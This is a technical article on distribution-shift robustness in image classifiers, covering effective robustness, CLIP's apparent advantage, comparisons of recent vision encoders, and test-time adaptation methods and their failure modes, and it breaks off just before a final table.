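Taori and colleagues describe two hypothetical models. One falls from 80% accuracy on ordinary images to 75% under a shift, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is one point more accurate under the shift, although it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5.

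The size of the loss is not a fair measure either, since a poor classifier has less to lose. Effective robustness instead compares a model with what is normal for its clean accuracy:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on ordinary images, acc₂ is its accuracy under the shift, and β(x) is the accuracy under the shift that one would expect from a model with clean accuracy x. The team estimated β from 78 standard models, which had trained only on ImageNet's usual training set and without any special robustness method. They fitted a straight line after rescaling both accuracies:

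logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b, where logit(x) = ln( x / (1 − x) )

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a step from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, is larger than a step from 50% to 51%. Taori and colleagues chose it because it gave the best fits.

The example leaves out β. With illustrative values of w = 1 and b = −0.6, the shift multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55.

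| | Falls from 80% to 75% | Falls from 90% to 76% |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a correct answer on ordinary images | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| Expected odds under the shift | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| Expected accuracy, β | 68.7% | 83.2% |
| Actual accuracy | 75% | 76% |
| Effective robustness, ρ | +6.3 points | −7.2 points |

On this baseline, a standard model that starts at 80% accuracy loses 11.3 points, while one that starts at 90% loses only 6.8. The more accurate model should therefore have lost fewer points than the other model, so its 14-point loss is worse than it appears from the raw drop alone.

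A training method can raise ρ and still make a model worse, by lowering its clean accuracy so far that its accuracy under the shift falls too. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when an intervention turns model f into f′:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Adversarial training shows why both measures are necessary. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a model gets credit for a video frame only if it also classifies the neighbouring frames correctly. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had an average ρ of +4.3 points on this test, but an average τ of −8.5 points. On average, they were more accurate than their clean accuracy predicted, but less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50. According to the team, a useful method needs positive values of both, which few of the 204 models achieved.

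### What the 204 models showed

For the standard models, clean accuracy predicted accuracy under natural shifts very closely. The fitted line explained practically all the variation between models on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and 95% of it on ObjectNet. ImageNetV2 therefore lowers scores without separating models any better than ImageNet does. Earlier work had found that people do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so the lower scores reflect a weakness in the networks, but one that nearly all of them share.

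Methods that help with corrupted images barely changed this. The table compares versions of ResNet-50. Its corruption average covers more types of corruption than the 15 in ImageNet-C.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on corrupted images (%) | ρ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 41.6 | −0.8 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | −0.5 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 53.9 | +0.7 |
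| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | −0.1 |

Combining the two augmentations raised accuracy on corrupted images by almost 17 points and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 by less than one.

Taori and colleagues tested whether this holds in general by correlating robustness to synthetic changes with effective robustness on each natural test, leaving out the standard models. Using effective robustness matters because better models do better on almost any two tests, so raw accuracies on the two would correlate anyway. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) makes a similar correction for language models, removing the part of each score that performance on familiar data predicts.

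| Natural test | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| Single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Single frames from YTBB-Robust (YouTube videos) | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The paper concludes that there is often "little to no transfer" from synthetic to natural robustness. That fits the results on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet but is too strong for the video frames, and whether it fits ImageNet-R depends on which models are included. Among models with robustness methods other than adversarial training, the correlation between corruptions and ImageNet-R was 0.76. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R, though it gained nothing useful on ImageNetV2. This supports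 the earlier finding by Hendrycks and colleagues that augmentation helps with renditions but not with every natural shift.

Training on a synthetic change may not improve robustness to a natural one, even when robustness to the two is correlated. An earlier study had linked robustness on video to robustness against colour changes. In Taori and colleagues' testbed, a model trained on images with altered colour saturation lost only 1% accuracy on such images, compared with 12% for a model without that training. On video, the first model lost 18% and the second lost 19%.

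Only training on larger and more varied data improved effective robustness on several natural shifts, and size alone did not explain the gains. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million Google images had an effective robustness (ρ) of −0.2, whereas a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes reached +2.1 and several models trained on a billion Instagram images reached about +1.5. Shrinking the ImageNet training set, by dropping either random images or whole classes, lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

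These gains on ImageNetV2 are close to the usual scatter around the line. The 2014 network GoogLeNet lies 1.0 point above the line, and the standard ResNet-50 lies 0.8 points below it. Sampling error alone is nearly half a point with 10,000 images. The evidence that extra data helps is much stronger on ImageNet-R, where the best model trained on extra data had a ρ of 29.1, although its training images may have included renditions.

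### ImageNet-A's bent line

A single line does not fit ImageNet-A. Because its makers kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images score close to chance, however much they differ from one another. Above that point, scores climb steeply. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted two lines on the logit scale that meet at ResNet-50's clean accuracy:

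- below it, logit(β(x)) = w₁ · logit(x) + b₁, which is nearly flat
- above it, logit(β(x)) = w₂ · logit(x) + b₂, which is steep

On the steep part, each additional percentage point of clean accuracy came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. The team took this as evidence that filtering for one model's failures does not necessarily make a test hard for later models. They compare it to Swag, a commonsense test from language research that was filtered in the same way. When Swag appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

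The steep part of the line also made ImageNet-A useful for telling strong models apart. The standard error of a score near 50% on its 7,500 images is about 0.6 points, roughly twice that of a score in the low nineties on the 10,000 ordinary validation images from the same classes. If the differences between models grow eightfold and the noise only doubles, small differences become much easier to detect. For models on the line, these are still mostly differences in clean accuracy, which ImageNet-A measured more finely.

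### Accuracy on the line

Some of the same researchers went on to ask how widely the straight-line pattern holds. Classical theory gives little reason to expect it. Its bounds have the form

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

where D and D′ are the original and shifted distributions and d is a distance between them. Such a bound limits how far apart a model's two accuracies can be, but two models with equal accuracy on D could still differ widely on D′.

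For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and ran 100,000 evaluations. They rescaled accuracies with the probit, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, which works much like the logit. R² is again the share of variation that the line explains.

| Training data | Shifted test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
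| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with added fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with altered brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, after pre-training on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, without pre-training | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

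On CIFAR-10.2, old methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests fell on the same line as modern networks. Changing a model's size, stopping its training early or training it on only part of the data moved it along the line but not off it.

Even when R² is high, two leading models half a point apart on the clean test can easily swap places on the shifted test because of the scatter around the line. The models in such a study range from very weak to very strong, so a line can reach a high R² by accounting for these large differences alone.

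The pattern also has exceptions. In Camelyon17, models must detect tumours in patches of tissue imaged at several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on a new hospital, and averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. The linear trend also did not hold for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 or for a different split of the wildlife images. Noise is one of the main corruption families in ImageNet-C, so some of that benchmark's scores may provide information that clean accuracy does not.

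*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, a small 2026 study, compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different settings. The networks had similar accuracy on familiar images but performed very differently on new classes. However, accuracy on familiar images was the best predictor tested of performance on corrupted images, though not a reliable one.

The broadest evidence comes from Wenzel and colleagues (2022), who fine-tuned and tested more than 31,000 networks across 172 pairs of datasets, with one dataset in each pair for training and the other for testing under a shift. Accuracy on the two tended to rise together, but the strength of the relation depended largely on the datasets. The near-perfect fit on ImageNetV2 can therefore be assumed only for similar reproductions. For other new test sets, researchers need to measure the relation before using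 clean accuracy as a substitute for accuracy under shift.

### CLIP far above the line

CLIP was the most striking departure from the ImageNet baseline. Radford and colleagues reported that zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75%. In the zoom study by Taesiri and colleagues, for example, CLIP ViT-L/14 lost 17 points between ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch, while a ResNet-50 with similar clean accuracy lost 53, so CLIP's drop was about two thirds smaller.

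CLIP's training images explain most of this advantage, as the experiments on ImageNet-R showed, and *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found the same pattern across several architectures.

The main objection to these figures is that β may be the wrong baseline for CLIP. β comes from models trained on ImageNet, whose training data closely resembles the validation images, while CLIP's training data resembles them somewhat less. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy may therefore understate how good a classifier it is. If so, β predicts too low an accuracy for CLIP under the shift, and the difference is mistaken for robustness.

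Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of clean test set can reverse which models look more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned Flickr images, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. When they plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models were generally above the ImageNet models and so looked more robust. They then plotted the same ImageNetV2 scores against accuracy on held-out YFCC images, and the ImageNet models were mostly above the YFCC models.

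### A baseline with two familiar tests

The repair is to predict shifted accuracy from two tests at once, one for each source of training data:

β(x, y) = expit( w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b )

Here x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet, y its accuracy on images from the other source, and expit the inverse of the logit. The line becomes a plane, and effective robustness is a model's height above it. Shi and colleagues proceeded as follows:

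1. Build a labelled test from the captioned web images by matching captions with ImageNet class names, and hold it out from training.
2. Train models on ImageNet alone, on the web images alone and on mixtures of both, with varying amounts of data, to obtain many combinations of x and y.
3. Fit the plane to all of them together, so that neither source of data sets the baseline.

They did this for YFCC and for a 15-million-image subset of LAION. The table shows the share of variation (R²) that each baseline explained among the 107 models in the LAION comparison.

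| Baseline | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy only | 0.992 | 0.216 | 0.281 | 0.849 |
| ImageNet and LAION accuracy | 0.999 | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.906 |

When effective robustness was calculated from accuracy on one familiar test, the LAION models averaged +5.96 points and the ImageNet models −5.05. Adding a second familiar test brought both averages to practically zero and lowered the YFCC models' average from +2.59 to +0.77. Shi and colleagues concluded that zero-shot CLIP models have no more effective robustness than ordinary classifiers.

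Adding a predictor can never worsen a fit on the models used to fit it, so models outside the fit provide better evidence. The team downloaded OpenCLIP models trained on LAION and found that the additional predictor reduced their average effective robustness from 22.6 points to 1.3. On ImageNet-R, the plane still left 7.5 points unexplained.

Whichever baseline is right, someone who has to classify sketches will still make fewer mistakes with CLIP. LAION contains many drawings, so a test sampled from it may contain them too. Holding accuracy on that test constant would then remove the benefit of having trained on drawings. Read this way, Shi and colleagues agree with Fang and colleagues that CLIP's advantage comes from the data. The two-test baseline matters when someone claims that a new training method has made a model more robust than its data would suggest.

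The paper acknowledges that the method has practical limits. It requires knowing what data each model was trained on, so it does not work for models with private training data. Each additional data source needs its own test and more models to fit the baseline. The paper leaves out ImageNet-A because the line relating accuracy on it to clean accuracy is bent.

### Where the leading encoders still differ

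Published comparisons of the newest vision encoders, the networks that turn an image into features for other software, mostly give plain accuracy. The table below combines three of them. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports zero-shot classification results for its own PE-Core models and others, and *IronViT* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) does the same for smaller encoders. *DINOv3* (2025) uses linear probes, simple classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels on top of an unchanged encoder. DINOv3 needs a probe because it learned from images without text.

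| Encoder | Test and year | ImageNet | V2 | A | R | Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCa (from 2022) | Zero-shot, 2025 | 86.3 | 80.7 | 90.2 | 96.5 | 77.6 | 82.7 |
| SigLIP 2 g-opt | Zero-shot, 2025 | 85.0 | 79.8 | 90.5 | 96.6 | 77.4 | 88.0 |
| PE-Core G | Zero-shot, 2025 | 85.4 | 80.2 | 92.6 | 96.5 | 76.5 | 88.2 |
| SigLIP 2 So400M | Zero-shot, 2026 | 83.8 | 77.8 | 85.6 | 95.8 | 76.0 | – |
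| PE-Core L | Zero-shot, 2026 | 83.6 | 77.9 | 90.2 | 95.3 | 73.5 | – |
| IronViT-Softmax | Zero-shot, 2026 | 83.3 | 76.9 | 82.0 | 94.1 | 71.2 | – |
| C-RADIOv4 | Zero-shot, 2026 | 81.1 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 94.6 | 68.9 | – |
| SigLIP 2 g | Linear probe, 2025 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 84.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 78.6 |
| PE-Core G | Linear probe, 2025 | 89.3 | 81.6 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 80.2 |
| DINOv3 7B | Linear probe, 2025 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 86.9 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 79.0 |

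Scores are comparable only if they come from the same kind of test. Adding a probe trained on ImageNet's labels raises PE-Core G's score on ImageNet by 3.9 points but lowers its scores on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. Even with the same kind of test, two teams can report slightly different scores for the same model. Bolya and colleagues report 89.0% for PE-Core L on ImageNet-A, while Huang and colleagues report 90.2%.

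The two strongest recent encoders in the zero-shot comparison, PE-Core G and SigLIP 2 g-opt, clearly differ on two of the six sets. If we treat the scores as independent, PE-Core G's 2.1-point lead on ImageNet-A is more than four standard errors, and SigLIP 2's 0.9-point lead on ImageNet-Sketch is more than three. The gap is less than two standard errors on the other four sets, although an image-by-image comparison might also separate the models on ImageNet. The smaller versions differ more on the first two sets, with PE-Core L 4.7 points ahead on ImageNet-A and SigLIP 2 So400M 2.5 points ahead on ImageNet-Sketch.

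Averages hide this. Bolya and colleagues report a mean over the six sets of 86.6% for PE-Core G and 86.2% for SigLIP 2 g-opt, but the two means are identical when ImageNet-A is excluded.

The same average makes it hard to judge their claim that better training techniques, and not just more data, improve robustness. With the data held fixed, raising the image resolution at the end of training added 0.5 points to clean accuracy and 1.4 to the six-set average. The larger gain could be effective robustness, or it could come from sets like ImageNet-A, where small gains in clean accuracy have gone along with gains several times as large.

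With linear probes, the encoders again differ most on ImageNet-A among the six sets, with PE-Core G and SigLIP 2 4.4 points apart. On ImageNetV2, all three are within 0.2 points of each other. ImageNet-C, the oldest of the robustness sets, separates them more than any of the six. DINOv3 scores 19.6 on it, PE-Core G 22.7 and SigLIP 2 30.0, where lower is better.

The sets differ in how much room they leave for improvement. Given Volkov and colleagues' estimates of wrong labels, a perfect model would score about 98.5% on ImageNet-R and 94% on ImageNet-A. The best zero-shot scores are 96.6% and 92.6%, so ImageNet-R is close to saturation, and ImageNet-A may not separate the leading models for much longer. On ImageNet-Sketch, the best model in the table is still CoCa, from 2022, whose 77.6% is well below the 94% that a perfect model would score given the wrong labels. In Akhtar and colleagues'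 terms, this looks more like stagnation than saturation.

ObjectNet makes it easy to test whether a harder version of an existing dataset separates models better. Researchers usually score models on the 113 classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, but zero-shot models can choose among all 313. Bolya and colleagues tested models both ways.

| Models compared | Gap on 113 classes | Gap on 313 classes |
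|---|---|---|
| PE-Core G over SigLIP 2 g-opt | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| PE-Core L over SigLIP 2 L | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| SigLIP 2 B over PE-Core B | 1.7 | 0.8 |

All six scores fell by 9 to 15 points. The gap grew enough to be statistically reliable for the large and medium-sized encoders, but halved for the smallest. The leading models differed far more when the subject matter changed. On iNaturalist, which contains plant and animal photographs labelled by species, PE-Core G scored 41.1% and SigLIP 2 g-opt scored 31.5%.

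## How test-time adaptation brought three benchmarks close to clean error

A robustness benchmark normally scores a fixed model, but a model can also adjust to unlabelled test images before it is scored. In *Adapting ImageNet-scale models to complex distribution shifts with self-learning*, Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) adapted an EfficientNet-L2 trained with Noisy Student in this way. Its top-1 error fell to 17.1% on ImageNet-C, 17.4% on ImageNet-R and 14.8% on ImageNet-A, compared with a clean error of 11.6%. They concluded in the abstract that "no substantial further progress can be expected". They later retitled the paper *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, and the final version omits some experiments and adds others.

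### What the model may learn from

| Setting | Labelled training images during adaptation | Unlabelled test images |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | No | No |
| Test-time adaptation | No | Yes |
| Joint training | Yes | Yes |

A score without adaptation measures how well a model handles conditions it has had no chance to adjust to. Test-time adaptation suits cases like a car driving into fog, where the car can collect many foggy images but has no labels for them and no copy of the training set. The car couldn't use joint training, usually called unsupervised domain adaptation, because that requires the original training data as well as images of the new conditions.

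Rusak and colleagues consider joint training the best choice when the amount of data and computing power allow it. They also tried test-time adaptation on digit-recognition networks already trained with one strong form of joint training, but it made no meaningful difference. Their ImageNet experiments use test-time adaptation, which needs much less computation at that scale.

### Measuring the normalisation statistics again

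The simplest adaptation changes only how a network rescales its internal signals. ResNet-50 and many similar networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep the outputs of each channel (a learned feature detector) in a steady range. Such a layer turns an output z into

y = γ · (z − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the channel's outputs, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β during training.

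A trained network with batch normalization normally centres and scales each channel's outputs using the mean μ and variance σ² from its training images. Fog or noise changes those outputs, so the old values no longer centre and scale them properly. Schneider and colleagues recomputed μ and σ² on the test images, which requires no labels and leaves the learned scale γ and shift β unchanged. This lowered ResNet-50's mCE, its ImageNet-C error relative to AlexNet's, from 76.7 to 62.2.

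### Training on the network's own guesses

Self-learning also changes the network's parameters, using predictions in place of labels. A teacher network classifies the test images, and a student network that starts as a copy of it trains on the results. Write Fⱼ(x) for the probability that the teacher gives to class j on image x, and fⱼ(x) for the student's probability. Rusak and colleagues compared four losses:

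- Hard pseudo-labels: −log f_ỹ(x), where ỹ = argmaxⱼ Fⱼ(x). The student treats the teacher's best guess as the correct label.
- Soft pseudo-labels: −Σⱼ Fⱼ(x) log fⱼ(x). The student learns from all of the teacher's probabilities.
- Entropy minimisation: −Σⱼ fⱼ(x) log fⱼ(x). A single network acts as teacher and student, and training makes its predictions more confident.
- Robust pseudo-labels: [1 − f_ỹ(x)^q] / q, with q between 0 and 1. The student again uses the teacher's best guess, but with the generalised cross-entropy loss.

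The generalised cross-entropy loss limits the harm from wrong guesses. As q approaches 0 it becomes the ordinary loss for hard labels, and at q = 1 it becomes the mean absolute error, which tolerates wrong labels better but is harder to train with. Differentiating it shows how it works:

∇ℓ_robust = f_ỹ(x)^q · ∇ℓ_hard

Each image's usual influence on training is multiplied by f_ỹ(x)^q, where f_ỹ(x) is the probability the student gives the label. With the team's usual choice of q = 0.8, an image keeps 92% of its influence if that probability is 0.9, but only 16% if it is 0.1.

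The more common safeguard is to discard images on which the teacher's confidence is below a threshold. With hard labels, a threshold of 0.5 lowered ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C's four held-out corruptions from 53.8 to 51.9. With the robust loss, mCE was 49.7 without a threshold and slightly higher with one, because the student had fewer images to learn from.

### Few parameters and a constantly updated teacher

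The best results for ResNet-50 came from changing only γ and β in the batch-normalisation layers. These make up about 53,000 of its 26 million parameters, or 0.2%. (One table in the final version gives 5,300, but ResNet-50 has 26,560 normalised channels with one scale and one shift each.)

With robust pseudo-labels, changing only the scales and shifts gave an mCE of 48.9 on the held-out corruptions. Changing every parameter gave 50.5 at the better of two learning rates, and changing only the last layer gave 60.2, no better than re-estimating the normalisation statistics. The scales and shifts are spread throughout the network, so they can correct a distortion where it first appears. Adapting so few parameters also takes less memory and probably limits how much wrong labels can change the network.

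The advantage does not hold for every architecture. Vision transformers adapted better when all their parameters could change. Networks with group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image, gained little. One such ResNet-50 improved only from an mCE of 55.0 to 54.4.

The team also varied how often the student's improvements were copied to the teacher. The table gives ResNet-50's mCE on the held-out corruptions.

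| Loss | Teacher never updated | After each pass through the images | After every training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard pseudo-labels | 57.1 | 53.8 | 50.2 |
| Soft pseudo-labels | 59.2 | 60.1 | 50.0 |
| Robust pseudo-labels | 54.0 | 49.7 | 49.2 |

Updating the teacher can provide better labels as the student improves, whereas a fixed teacher keeps producing the same wrong labels. Soft labels gain most from constant updates because a student identical to its teacher already minimises the soft loss, so it learns almost nothing. Updating the teacher at every step turns soft-label training into entropy minimisation, which can always lower its loss by making predictions more confident. For robust labels, updating at every step was only half a point better than updating after each pass.

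### Results on ImageNet-C, -R and -A

Rusak and colleagues chose the learning rate and training length on the held-out corruptions, then used the same settings for all three benchmarks. Choosing the settings on the test images would have required their labels. The results for EfficientNet-L2 are below.

| Test and measure | Unadapted | Entropy minimisation | Robust pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
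| ImageNet-C, mCE | 28.3 | 23.0 | 22.0 |
| ImageNet-R, top-1 error (%) | 23.5 | 19.7 | 17.4 |
| ImageNet-A, top-1 error (%) | 16.5 | 15.5 | 14.8 |

The 28.3 in the table is the published score. The team's own copy of the network scored 28.9 before adaptation, probably because of small differences in image preparation, so adaptation helped slightly more than the table shows.

On ImageNet-C, every network they tested improved. These are mCEs:

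| Network | Unadapted | New normalisation statistics | Robust pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 62.2 | 50.5 |
| ResNeXt-101, ImageNet only | 66.6 | 56.8 | 43.2 |
| ResNeXt-101, pre-trained on Instagram | 51.7 | 51.8 | 40.9 |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5 | 38.1 | 34.8 |
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | 28.3 | – | 22.0 |

More than half of ResNet-50's improvement came from the new statistics, before any training on pseudo-labels. The Instagram network gained nothing from new statistics but almost 11 points from self-learning, so adaptation still helped despite the network's large training set.

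On ImageNet-C, adaptation kept the five networks in the same order but brought them closer together. The gap between the ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet and the one pre-trained on Instagram shrank from 14.9 points to 2.3.

ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R fell from 63.8% to 54.1%. On ImageNet-A, its accuracy rose only from 0% to 0.13%, which is below chance. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so nearly every pseudo-label was wrong from the start.

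### Whether further progress was still possible

EfficientNet-L2's clean error of 11.6% is a poor estimate of the lowest error possible on these benchmarks. Even on ImageNet-C, which uses the same photographs and classes as the clean test set, adaptation removed only about half of the top-1 error that the corruptions had added.

ImageNet-R's 200 classes are easier to tell apart than the full 1,000 in ImageNet, and ResNet-50's clean error on those 200 is only a third of its error on the full set. If the same proportion held for EfficientNet-L2, its clean error on the 200 classes would be about 4%, far below the 17.4% it reached on renditions. ImageNet-A uses a different set of 200 classes and photographs selected for difficulty, so clean error on typical photographs is a poor guide to the lowest error a model could reach on it. Wrong labels set a firmer limit on both benchmarks, and Volkov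 and colleagues estimate that a perfect model would have an error of about 6% on ImageNet-A and 1.5% on ImageNet-R.

Adapting a model to clean images can also change its clean error. *Mint* (2025) reports that its method for adapting CLIP raised the ViT-L/14 model's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs from 73.0% to 75.6%. Comparing a model's adapted score on shifted images with its unadapted score on clean images can therefore make the remaining gap look too small.

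Results from later models settled the question. The 2025 scores below come from Bolya and colleagues' encoder comparisons and those in *DINOv3*, and none used test-time adaptation.

| Test and measure | EfficientNet-L2, adapted, 2021 | Best of the encoders compared in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, mCE | 22.0 | 19.6 (DINOv3) |
| ImageNet-R, top-1 error (%) | 17.4 | 3.4 (SigLIP 2 g-opt) |
| ImageNet-A, top-1 error (%) | 14.8 | 7.4 (PE-Core G) |

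Error on ImageNet-A halved, and error on ImageNet-R fell by four fifths. Much of the web-scale models' lead on ImageNet-R may come from renditions in their training data, but the benchmark clearly had room for better scores. The final version of the 2021 paper more cautiously calls the adapted network's error rates "well-acceptable".

The original judgement was also based on one network with 480 million parameters. Even after adaptation, ResNet-50's mCE was 50.5, when it would have been about 31 if corruptions had added nothing to its clean error. None of the three benchmarks was close to saturation for researchers working on networks the size of ResNet-50.

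### Adapted and unadapted scores measure different things

An adapted score on ImageNet-C estimates how well a model would do after processing many foggy pictures, whereas an unadapted score estimates how well it would do on the first one. Rusak and colleagues adapted ResNet-50 on up to 50,000 images of each corruption at each severity, going through them five times with robust pseudo-labels. They defend this setting for changes that happen slowly, such as the weather around a car, or for images that arrive in batches from one device. It would not suit a photo service that receives unrelated pictures from many users.

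Comparing an adapted model's score with an unadapted model's can reverse their ranking. With robust pseudo-labels, an ordinary ResNet-50 has an mCE of 50.5, better than the 53.6 of an unadapted ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. But giving the augmented network new normalisation statistics lowers its mCE to 45.4, which puts it ahead again. Scores after adaptation also depend on batch size. Reducing it from 128 images to 16 raised ResNet-50's mCE on the held-out corruptions from 48.9 to 53.8.

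An average can also hide a corruption on which adaptation barely works. At severity 5, robust pseudo-labels lowered a ResNet-18's average error from 85.4% to 61.9%, compared with 66.3% for the older Test-Time Training method. But on low-contrast images, robust pseudo-labels lowered error only from 96.6% to 93.2%, while Test-Time Training reached 64.7%. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compared three methods on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C, and also concluded that average accuracy can mask systematic failures.

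### Overconfidence and forgetting

Both entropy minimisation and pseudo-labels reward confidence whether or not the prediction is right. A common way to measure the damage is the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · | accuracy(b) − confidence(b) |

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. A model has an ECE of zero when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Rusak and colleagues found that self-learning raised ResNet-50's ECE on ImageNet-C from 2.3% to 10.6%, and from 2.9% to 18.7% at severity 5. They report identical figures for entropy minimisation and robust pseudo-labels at every severity, which suggests a copying error in one of the two rows. Although the adapted model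 makes fewer mistakes, it would be harder to use in a system that hands uncertain cases to a person.

The adapted networks also became slightly worse at their original task, classifying clean photographs. After adaptation to severity 5, ResNet-50's accuracy on these fell from 74.2% to an average of 69.8% with robust pseudo-labels and 68.0% with entropy minimisation. The team had restored the normalisation statistics for clean images before this test, so the drop came from the changed scales and shifts.

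### Collapse after too much training

A network can minimise its entropy by assigning every image to the same class with complete confidence, so training can lower the loss while accuracy falls. The table shows ResNet-50's mCE on the held-out corruptions during entropy minimisation. On these corruptions, a network that got every image wrong would score about 134.

| Passes through the images | Learning rate 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
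|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| 1 | 54.3 | 50.0 | 72.5 |
| 2 | 52.4 | 50.9 | 96.5 |
| 5 | 50.7 | 53.5 | 131.2 |

At the best learning rate, the score was best after one pass and then slowly worsened, while the highest rate left the network almost unusable. Robust pseudo-labels were more stable but also failed at the highest rate, where the mCE rose from 52.5 after one pass to 76.3 after five. Someone adapting a deployed model has no labels to detect this decline, so they have to use other data to decide when to stop.

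The team also analysed collapse mathematically. They wrote both kinds of self-learning as one loss with separate temperatures for teacher and student:

ℓ = −Σⱼ softmaxⱼ(teacher / τₜ) · log softmaxⱼ(student / τₛ)

A higher temperature τ makes the probabilities more even. If a linear model's outputs shrink to zero, it can no longer tell data points apart. With two data points, this provably does not happen if τₛ > τₜ for pseudo-labels or τₛ > τₜ/2 for entropy minimisation. The usual settings satisfy these conditions, since hard labels correspond to τₜ near 0 and entropy minimisation uses τₛ = τₜ = 1. ResNet-50 still collapsed at those settings, so the result helps with choosing temperatures but does not guarantee stability in a real network.

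Collapse remains a problem with newer models. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* studied a method that tunes the text prompt for each image and then resets it. Without resets, accuracy fell below 10% within four blocks of 500 images and ended near 3%. According to *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), standard adaptation benchmarks are unsuitable for testing long-term stability. Researchers therefore run longer tests. For example, *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) repeats the usual test sequences 20 times.

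### No gain on mixed domains in WILDS

WILDS is a collection of datasets with shifts that arise in practice, such as new hospitals or regions. Rusak and colleagues tested adaptation on three of them: Camelyon17 (tumour images), RxRx1 (microscope images of cells given different genetic treatments), and FMoW (satellite images of buildings and land use). The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent on the shifted test sets.

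| Dataset | Unadapted | New normalisation statistics | Entropy minimisation | Robust pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 63.1 | 88.0 | 91.6 | 91.0 |
| RxRx1 | 29.7 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 29.4 |
| FMoW | 52.9 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.1 |

The Camelyon17 test images all come from one new hospital, so a single adjustment can suit all of them. The other two test sets mix several experimental batches or regions, with few images from each. The team suggests that this mixing explains why adaptation didn't help on them. That is probably not the whole explanation, because ImageNet-R also mixes styles such as cartoons, sculptures and tattoos, and adaptation helped there.

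Even on Camelyon17, the gain depends on the method and setup. In *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025), entropy minimisation left accuracy at 62.3%, while the SHOT method raised it to 80.3%. Most of the gain in the 2021 experiment came from new normalisation statistics, not the entropy loss.

### Whether adaptation still helps strong models

Recent studies find that adaptation can still help web-scale models, but the size of the gain depends on the test. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* compared more than 20 methods on CLIP ViT-B/16. *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used SigLIP to test seven methods that adapt to one image at a time. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the best method for each test.

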